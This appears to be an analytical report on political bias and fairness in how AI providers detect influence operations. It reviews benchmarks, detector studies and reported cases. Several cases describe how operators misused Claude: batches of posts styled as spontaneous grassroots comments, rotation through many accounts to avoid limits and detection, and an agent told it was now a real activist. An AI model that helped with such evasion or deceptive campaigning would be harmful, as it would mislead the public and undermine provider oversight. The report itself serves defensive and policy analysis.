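The comparison is flawed because criticism of a government is more contentious than the enlargement of NATO. OpenAI's models also complied less with the claims about China, by 12 to 18 points, which may only reflect caution about serious accusations. A better control would also include equally serious factual criticism of the United States, India or Saudi Arabia. DeepSeek V4 Flash's 78-point drop is probably too large for general caution to explain, especially since it complied with two-thirds of the propaganda claims.

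Part of Kimi's result comes from a content filter run by its provider, Moonshot, rather than from the model. The filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts critical of China before the model could answer. This shows that a provider can filter requests by political subject, even when the content is true. The test doesn't show whether Moonshot also penalises the accounts that send these prompts.

### How three countries shape the benchmark

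Quelle and colleagues chose Russia, China and Iran because they are authoritarian and because their operations against democracies are well documented. That choice is sensible for a benchmark about threats to democracies, but it leaves out the UAE, Israeli and French firms, and every domestic campaign. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every claim from those three countries and still write the "Deadshot" testimony against the Muslim Brotherhood.

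This could affect enforcement if a provider used the benchmark to improve its safeguards. The easiest way to raise a score is to teach a model to recognise the three governments' current arguments. A classifier trained on the same material would improve only at catching those governments' operations.

Honest users could suffer too, because the prompts don't establish that the user is being deceptive. Quelle and colleagues describe one Russian theme, that Ukraine cannot win, and acknowledge that it is a prediction nobody can conclusively call true or false. Many people with no link to Moscow believe it. Someone who asks for a post making that argument could be a Russian contractor or a pensioner in Ohio, and the benchmark counts helping either of them as a failure.

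The benchmark also relies on models at almost every stage, including rating harm, checking facts and judging responses. The judge agreed with human labels on whether a model had complied 92.3% of the time. But if the model that rates harm tends to rate claims from one of the three countries as more harmful, more of that country's claims will enter the test.

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) covers more countries, with 585 harmful political requests that refer to 34 countries, on subjects such as propaganda, surveillance and election interference. The models tested had the weakest safeguards on requests connected with Latin America, the United States and the United Kingdom, as one would expect if developers had concentrated on the misconduct of America's adversaries.

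But this could also be due to chance or to differences between the requests. The dataset contains only 169 mentions of countries, an average of five each. Many of the German requests concern the Nazis and many of the Russian ones concern Stalin, whose crimes any model would recognise. Asking for the same fake endorsements in 34 countries would be a much better test of whether the country itself mattered.

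### Left and right in earlier models

The closest thing to a matched test for political parties is DisElect, a set of 2,200 requests for election disinformation in Britain. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025) used fixed templates and changed only details such as the politician, the allegation and whether the supposed writer was left-wing or right-wing. Half of the requests concerned 50 members of parliament, including 20 Labour and 20 Conservative.

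Of the 13 models, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. All three refused right-wing personas more often than left-wing ones. They were also more likely to refuse to write about a Labour politician than a Conservative, and about a woman than a man.

Both political differences would have favoured the left, because a propagandist would have found it harder to invent right-wing citizens and to smear Labour politicians. The researchers suggested that the gap between politicians could have come from safety training, or from the models recognising some names better than others. With only 20 politicians from each main party, a few well-known names could have had a large effect.

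These results show that safeguards can differ between political sides even when the request is otherwise identical, and that an overall refusal rate would hide the difference. Because the models date from 2019 to 2024, the results are now mainly of historical interest and don't show that current models lean the same way.

### Languages other than English

All the prompts in InfoOps Bench are in English. Quelle and colleagues think models would probably comply more often in other languages, and cite 2026 research that found weaker safety features outside English, especially in languages with little training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the quality of Claude's output varies by language.

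If Claude writes less well in a language, it will probably also be worse at judging conversations in it. Enforcement in that language could then be both too weak and too harsh. A classifier that reads Amharic badly may miss the instruction that gives away an operation, and it may also mistake a local idiom for a threat. Facebook removed innocent Arabic speakers' posts for much the same reason. Operators who work in a language the model handles badly would also be more likely to get its help and less likely to be detected.

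A speaker's dialect can also affect a model's judgement. In *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), nearly all the models judged dialect speakers more negatively on most traits, but associated them with friendliness. Telling a model that someone spoke a dialect often had a stronger effect than showing it text in the dialect. When larger and smaller models differed significantly, the larger one usually showed more bias, so providers can't assume that a more capable classifier will be fairer.

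This study examined stereotypes rather than politics or moderation, but it suggests that a fair test of a classifier should vary the description of the user separately from the language. If the same conversation gets different risk scores in standard German and Bavarian, the provider needs to know whether the difference comes from errors in processing Bavarian or from a stereotype about its speakers. Better language training might fix the errors, but not necessarily the stereotype.

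### What Anthropic's tests measure

In April 2026, Anthropic published several relevant tests of its models, including one with 600 election prompts. Half were harmful, such as requests for misinformation, and half were legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, which is about one mistake. The test can show whether Claude refuses too much or too little overall, but one mistake is too few to show whether it treats parties or countries differently.

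Anthropic tested its models on simulated influence operations in which the supposed operator worked towards a goal step by step over several turns of conversation. Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90% of the time and Opus 4.7 94%. Failure rates of 6% to 10% leave room for differences by source, country or language, but Anthropic published no breakdown that would show them.

Anthropic also tested whether models could plan and run a campaign without human help. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were on. Without safeguards, only Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 also refused such tasks in an updated test. The company reported that Opus 5 gave fewer failed or borderline answers than its predecessor in a new set of multi-turn election conversations.

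The even-handedness test is the most relevant to political bias. Anthropic gives Claude prompts expressing views from across the political spectrum and scores how consistently and impartially it engages with them. A model that defended one position at length and the opposing one in a single sentence would score badly. Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. Anthropic has published the method and data, so outsiders can repeat the test. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle political speech.

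A score of 95% doesn't show whether the remaining lapses favour one side. More importantly, the test measures what Claude says to a user, whereas enforcement depends on how a classifier scores the user's conversation and what a reviewer decides. Suppose a Democratic volunteer and a Republican volunteer each ask for help with a letter, and Claude writes two equally good ones. A separate classifier then gives the Republican's conversation a higher risk score, and a reviewer closes the account. Claude would still get a perfect score for even-handedness, even though only the Republican lost access.

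Conversely, a model might refuse one party's requests more often while the provider bans both parties' deceptive users at the same rate. The prompts in these tests also lack the information that investigators have about a real account, such as its location, VPN and history. Anthropic also tests whether details such as gender, race or religion affect Claude's answers on subjects like jobs and healthcare. It doesn't list nationality among its examples, and these tests also measure answers rather than bans.

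Outside researchers could test a model somewhat closer to the classifiers that providers use. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable model built on the same approach as Safety Reasoner, which takes a written policy and a conversation and returns a verdict with its reasoning. A researcher could give it a policy against covert influence and matched conversations that differ only in the user's stated nationality, much as Germani and Spitale varied the stated nationality of authors. The results would apply only to that model and policy, but they would measure judgments about whether a conversation breaks a rule, rather than whether the model agrees with it.

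## Are behavioural signals neutral, and do they catch enough?

A model may judge the same words differently depending on who seems to have written them, so one remedy is to rely less on the words. Investigators would look at how accounts behave, for example whether one person runs dozens of them or invents the people who sign the posts, and would ignore which side the posts take. A provider could then apply one rule to operations with very different politics. The rule can still be unfair, because honest users in some countries and professions behave more like covert operators than other honest users do. It also misses operators who do little that looks unusual.

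### From Meta's policy to AI providers

Facebook introduced the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" in July 2018. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) traces how the platforms' definitions developed. Facebook's first definition covered groups that "mislead others on who they are or what they are doing". In October 2019, the company narrowed it to operations in which fake accounts were central. Neither definition mentions the content of the messages. Twitter's 2018 definition of an information operation instead required the company to be able to link the people involved to a government or state-linked actor. It would not have covered a private firm that secretly promoted an opposition candidate through fake accounts.

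In 2019, Camille François, then at Graphika, described disinformation campaigns in terms of manipulative actors, deceptive behaviour and harmful content, which became known as the ABC framework. The framework helps explain why companies prefer to act on behaviour. To judge the actor, a company has to establish who is behind the accounts, which takes time and may tempt it to rely on nationality. To judge the content, it has to decide what is true or acceptable. But it can often show that one person is posing as 50 people without identifying that person or judging what the accounts say.

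*Recapping Our 2022 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Enforcements* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) says that Meta's takedowns "focus on behavior rather than the content". Two-thirds of the networks Meta had removed since 2017 were aimed at least partly at people in their own country, and foreign location clues are little help in detecting such networks. One Mexican network supported two rivals for the same office, so investigators would have learned very little from its politics. OpenAI, where Nimmo now works, takes a similar approach.

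Meta has never judged networks by behaviour alone. Mannocci and colleagues report that in 2021 Facebook added a category for networks of mostly genuine users who organise to break its rules and cause harm. To apply that category, someone has to decide what counts as harm.

At an AI provider, "behaviour" includes patterns that software can measure without understanding the text, such as how many accounts a person uses or how often they request a batch of the same size. It also includes instructions such as "make these look like ordinary citizens", which somebody has to read. A check that uses such instructions depends on content, although it can still ignore political side.

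### Three operations with different politics

Three of the cases Anthropic published in September 2026 show how much behavioural signals can reveal. LKM, the French advertising agency, registered the domains for its roughly 70 fake news sites within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all from a single deployment. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. More than 250 fake commenting accounts, most created that June and July, helped spread the network's articles.

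None of this evidence depends on whether Congo or Rwanda was in the right. Investigators had to read the articles to discover that the network gave the same story opposite slants for different audiences, and to look up the reporters to learn that they didn't exist. But these findings would count against LKM whichever slant a reader preferred. The political content mattered more for attribution. The sites carried 318 articles about Congo that typically supported its government, one sign that a customer might have a stake in the conflict.

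The Kenyan user supplied topics, talking points and hashtags and asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time. In several sessions, Claude packaged the tweets with a tool for copying the whole set. The tweets praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices and said the opposition coalition was breaking apart. The most incriminating evidence was an instruction to make the posts look like spontaneous grassroots comments instead of a coordinated campaign. This instruction would have been just as deceptive if the tweets had attacked the minister.

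In Bangladesh, the operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and used a program that asked for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image prompts on each run. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, 300 stories and 1,500 image prompts, the output of about 100 runs. A second script scheduled the finished videos on YouTube a month ahead. Someone who knew no Bengali could spot this pattern, but it proves only that the work was automated. A teacher could run the same program to produce exercises in spotting fake news, though the operator's remark that nobody knew the news was fake rules out that explanation here.

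| Case | Visible without understanding the text | Required reading, but no political opinion | What the politics helped to establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LKM, France | Shared hosting, domains registered together, near-simultaneous articles | Invented reporters, opposite slants on one story | Who the customers might be |
| Kenya | Fixed batches of 50, ready to copy | Instruction to look spontaneous | Which party might benefit |
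| Bangladesh | 29 accounts, fixed batch sizes, scheduled videos | Admission that the news was fake | Which party might benefit |

In all three cases, Anthropic could justify a ban without taking a political side, but the way it found the operations may still have been biased. If investigators apply a fair test only to accounts they already suspect, any skew in their suspicions carries over into the bans.

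### Honest users who behave the same way

In work for retail brands, the Kenyan user turned one promotional message into a series of apparently independent tweets, with a link in every fifth post. Disguised advertising misleads customers, but it isn't a political influence operation. Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to manipulate narratives. A detector built around large batches of short posts would therefore flag more marketers in Kenya than in a country where agencies mostly buy labelled advertisements. Some of those marketers would be working openly for their clients.

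Using several accounts is also ambiguous. The Bangladeshi operator did it to get round usage limits as well as to avoid detection. A student who can't afford a subscription might open three free accounts just to get round the limits. Twenty-nine accounts are much harder to explain, but a low threshold would mostly catch people trying to save money. VPN use is ambiguous too, since it depends heavily on local censorship and on the providers' own country bans.

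Posting times can indicate where an account's user lives. *Beyond Content* (Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu, 2026) found that Reddit accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency were most active between 12:00 and 14:00 UTC. That is early morning in the United States, but mid-afternoon in both St Petersburg, where the agency worked, and Nairobi. The study's classifier didn't use the time of day, but if a provider added it as a behavioural feature, ordinary Kenyans would look more like Russian operators than ordinary Americans would.

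Coordination is a particularly poor sign of deception during elections, when honest campaigners try hard to coordinate. In *The influence of coordinated behavior on toxicity*, Loru, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) scored 10,782 of the most active retweeters before the 2019 British general election by how similar their retweets were. The 5,450 users rated most coordinated included the official accounts of the Labour Party, the Conservative Party and BBC News. The researchers removed 12 such accounts by hand.

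Those 12 were easy to recognise, but the list probably also included many party volunteers whom nobody would recognise. The cut-off was the median score, so the method would have labelled about half of the users as coordinated regardless of how they behaved. Coordinated users on both sides typically spread less toxic content than others. If a company treated a high score as suspicious, it would be more suspicious of the party with the better-organised volunteers.

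### One checklist, three users

Suppose a provider checks accounts for five signals that software can measure without understanding the text. The table applies this checklist to the real Kenyan case and two hypothetical users. One is a party's campaign office, where four employees write suggested posts for 50 volunteers to publish under their own names. The other is a group of Belarusian exiles in Warsaw who translate news about protests and use VPNs because they fear surveillance.

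| Signal | Kenyan operator | Campaign office | Exile group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large batches of short posts | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same template across sessions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Several accounts for the same work | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden location | Not reported | No | Yes |
| Output ready for copying or scheduling | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Score** | **3** | **4** | **4** |

The only covert operation has the lowest score. If the provider reviews accounts that score at least three, it examines all three users, and raising the threshold to four leaves only the two innocent ones. Different weights might help, but the signals would still measure how organised the work is rather than whether it is deceptive.

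A more useful sixth question would be whether the user is trying to present one writer as many independent people. The Kenyan operator clearly was, but the campaign office wasn't, since each post would come from a real volunteer who agreed with it. An exile who writes as "Alena" to protect her family is hiding her name but not inventing an extra supporter. Asking this question can also help catch exiles who do deceive people, such as the MEK operators who told an AI agent that it was now a real activist.

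However, somebody has to read the conversation to answer that question, and even that may not be enough. If the campaign manager asks for 50 posts that "sound like ordinary voters", a reviewer can't tell from the request whether the volunteers exist. The provider could ask for evidence, which a registered party could easily supply, but the exiles might reasonably refuse to identify their members to a foreign company. So even a neutral question could put the exiles at greater risk of losing their accounts.

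### How well detectors work on unfamiliar operations

Training detectors on messages alone risks political bias. *Who Let The Trolls Out?* (2018) analysed 10 million posts by Russian and Iranian state-sponsored accounts and found that the Russian accounts supported Donald Trump and the Iranian ones opposed him. A classifier trained on only one of these sets could learn to treat an ordinary opinion about Trump as a sign of foreign influence. The study also found that the accounts' behaviour changed over time, so behavioural detectors can go out of date.

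In the Reddit study, Schneider and colleagues compared detection based on what accounts did with detection based on what they wrote. Their data covered 12,064 users, including 99 accounts that Reddit had linked to the Internet Research Agency. The behavioural classifier modelled sequences of actions, such as starting a thread or replying to a comment. Its F1 score was 94.9%, against 91.2% for a text classifier. After three actions per user, the best behavioural score was 91.4% and the text classifier's was 74.2%. Many of the Russian accounts began by starting several threads in quick succession, while new users more often joined existing discussions.

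These results are impressive, but they cover one organisation on one platform between 2015 and 2018. Reddit had originally listed 944 accounts, most of which had no visible activity left to study. Reddit's own detection methods produced the list, so it may overrepresent accounts whose behaviour was easy to notice. The classifier consistently missed three of the 99 accounts. These three mostly replied to other people, as ordinary users do, and nothing obvious in their posts pointed to Russia. Reddit may have identified them from private data such as network addresses, or it may have been wrong about them.

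Providers also need to catch operations they haven't seen before, and the evidence on that is mixed. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2022), in *Exposing Influence Campaigns in the Age of LLMs*, built a detector that used the sequence of an account's posts and shares and the reactions they received, but none of the text. Its AUC, the chance that it would rate a random operator's account as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, was 91% for Russian accounts from the 2016 US election. It fell to 80% for other campaigns.

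*Inductive detection of Influence Operations via Graph Learning* (Gabriel, Broniatowski and Johnson, 2023) had more success with models trained on operations from two of three countries (Russia, China and Iran) and tested on the third. The models used the websites that accounts linked to and the networks formed when accounts shared the same links. Before training, the researchers removed websites that appeared mainly in known operations, so that the models couldn't memorise them. A neural network scored almost as well on an unfamiliar country as on later campaigns from a familiar one, while a random forest, a simpler model, scored more than five points lower on the unfamiliar country. The link-sharing networks had roughly ten times as much influence on the neural network's decisions as the websites did.

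In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors based on text, on how posts spread, and on both. Average F1 scores were between 84% and 92% when the training and test accounts belonged to the same state actor, but only between 52% and 55% when they belonged to different ones.

| Study | Evidence used | Familiar actor or country | Unfamiliar one |
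| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ezzeddine and colleagues | Actions and reactions | AUC 91% | AUC 80% |
| Gabriel and colleagues, neural network | Links and networks | F1 91.1% | F1 89.9% |
| Gabriel and colleagues, random forest | Links and networks | F1 86.6% | F1 81.1% |
| Tian and Rizoiu | Text, spread or both | F1 84–92% | F1 52–55% |

AUC and F1 measure different things, and the studies used different accounts, so only the changes within each row are informative. The choice of accounts probably explains part of the disagreement. Gabriel and colleagues kept only accounts that had shared at least 200 links, which gave their models plenty of data. Tian and Rizoiu compared operators with ordinary users who discussed the same topics and posted about as often, which is a harder test and closer to the problem an AI provider faces.

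Their results support the concern that detectors built on past cases will miss unfamiliar operators, even if the detectors never consider nationality. The more one group's behaviour differed from another's, the worse a detector trained on the first group performed on the second. More varied training can help. When Tian and Rizoiu trained a detector against simulated operators with a range of strategies, its F1 score on unfamiliar actors was 81%, while the detector they compared it with scored 62%.

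All of these figures come from social media. A chatbot has no threads, retweets or public replies, so a provider would have to rely on other behaviour, such as the timing and size of requests.

### Coordination without deception

Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, looked for coordination before examining the messages. They searched 4.5 million tweets from late 2023 for accounts with unusually similar activity and found 11 groups containing 541 accounts. They then checked the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had shared. Twelve were misleading, all from three of the groups.

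Most of the other groups were involved in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The members of one had all posted the same text calling for restraint, which came from an open campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation. Campaigns often give supporters a text to copy, so the similarity may have an innocent explanation. But the accounts had posted almost nothing else of their own and retweeted heavily, so the researchers thought somebody might have used bots to promote the campaign.

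The three-group figure may be too low. A language model flagged 12 posts as misleading, and a researcher checked only those, so nobody would have noticed any misleading posts it missed. Another group repeatedly copied a contested claim about a hospital explosion, but its posts weren't retweeted often enough to be included.

The study also measured whether posts were misleading rather than whether the accounts were fake. The Chinese data-centre campaign used mostly accurate or arguable claims, so a fact-check might have cleared it. A sincere person can also share a false story. Elmas and colleagues concluded that their signals couldn't reliably separate genuine collective action from inauthentic behaviour, and that coordination alone wasn't enough to justify moderation. They recommended prioritising groups that both coordinate and spread misleading claims. An AI provider following a rule against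 deception would instead need evidence of fake identities or hidden sponsorship.

### What behaviour misses

Most coordination research compares accounts with each other, but an AI provider may have only one account to examine. In five of the nine influence cases Anthropic reported, the operation used a single Claude account. LKM's network included hundreds of sites and social media accounts, but it was one customer on Claude. A provider can look for batches and templates within such an account, but a careful operator who drafts a few posts a day may leave neither.

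The UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood also ran through a single account. Its operator kept reusing one instruction file, as many honest businesses do. The evidence of deception was in the text, so a provider that refused to read political material would have had little reason to ban this user.

An operation isn't necessarily easier to detect because it uses several accounts. The MEK operators shared no account infrastructure on Claude and showed no visible signs of coordination. They worked through a shared AI agent whose memory files held instructions, approved sources and lists of banned words. Anthropic noted that in such operations, the people producing content don't need to coordinate with or even know each other. To connect the users, investigators had to notice that the users followed the same playbook and kept referring to the organisation's leaders.

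Language models also remove some of the clues that social media companies have relied on. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulation for testing detectors on Telegram, notes that models make it easy to avoid surface signals such as many accounts posting the same content at the same time. It cites earlier research in which older bot detectors lost accuracy on a simulated network run by a language model. A platform searching for identical text would miss the Kenyan user's 50 differently worded tweets, for example, although the AI provider could see that they came from one request.

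### Reading content later, and only where necessary

One compromise is to use behaviour to select accounts and read their content only to confirm deception. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to influence operations. A behavioural filter flags 80% of those 1,000 and 2% of the innocent accounts. Reviewers then read the flagged accounts' conversations and confirm 90% of the influence accounts among them, but wrongly confirm 1% of the innocent ones.

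| | Read every account | Behaviour first, then reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts read | 1,000,000 | 20,780 |
| Offenders banned | 900 | 720 |
| Innocent users banned | 9,990 | About 200 |

The filter prevents about 98% of the wrongful bans and spares most users from having anyone read their conversations. It also lets 180 more offenders keep their accounts. Better reviewers couldn't find these offenders, because the filter never sends their accounts for review. A provider would therefore still need tips and other leads to find operators who behave normally.

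The compromise doesn't remove skew from the filter either. If the filter flags 10% of honest users in a country where VPNs are common, instead of 2%, wrongful bans there rise from 20 to 100 per 100,000 honest users, even if reviewers treat every case alike. The provider could reduce the gap by leaving VPN use out of the filter and considering it only when other evidence suggests a false identity.

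Schneider and colleagues also recommend combining behaviour with text and sending uncertain cases to analysts instead of punishing the accounts automatically. That is sensible, but an analyst who can see the user's country and politics may reintroduce the bias that the behavioural filter was supposed to avoid.

Blind review could reduce that risk. Someone else would replace the names of countries, parties and politicians before a case reached the reviewer. In the Kenyan case, the reviewer might then read that a user requested 50 posts praising Politician A for stopping a price rise, and told the model to make them look spontaneous. The reviewer could decide whether this broke the rules without knowing that the case came from Kenya or that Politician A was in government.

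The file should still record that the operator gave a false location. It could describe the operator as posing as a local newsroom in a country where they weren't based, without naming either country. The instruction to keep the UAE out of the UN testimony could be reworded as an instruction not to mention "the sponsor's country".

Masking would inevitably remove some useful information. The MEK network changed the Iranian protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" to "Woman, Resistance, Freedom", which an expert would recognise as the MEK's version. A reviewer reading a masked translation would probably miss it. Masking would also be slow, and reviewers might recognise a well-known case anyway. A provider could start with a sample, giving the same files to one group of reviewers with the names and to another without them. If ban rates differed more between countries when reviewers could see the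 names, that would be good evidence that nationality was affecting their decisions. No provider has published such a trial.

The MEK slogan mattered mainly for attribution, which is a good reason to separate attribution from the decision to ban. One reviewer could decide whether the user had deceived people, and regional experts could then investigate who was responsible. The Kenyan and Bangladeshi cases show that the ban doesn't need to wait for the experts' answer.

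Investigators can't completely separate behavioural signals from the operator's identity. They may need to know who is behind one account to find the others, and evidence about the operator's identity may also be the best evidence of deception. To enforce Anthropic's ban on hidden sponsorship, a reviewer has to know that a sponsor exists, but doesn't need to know which government or party it is.
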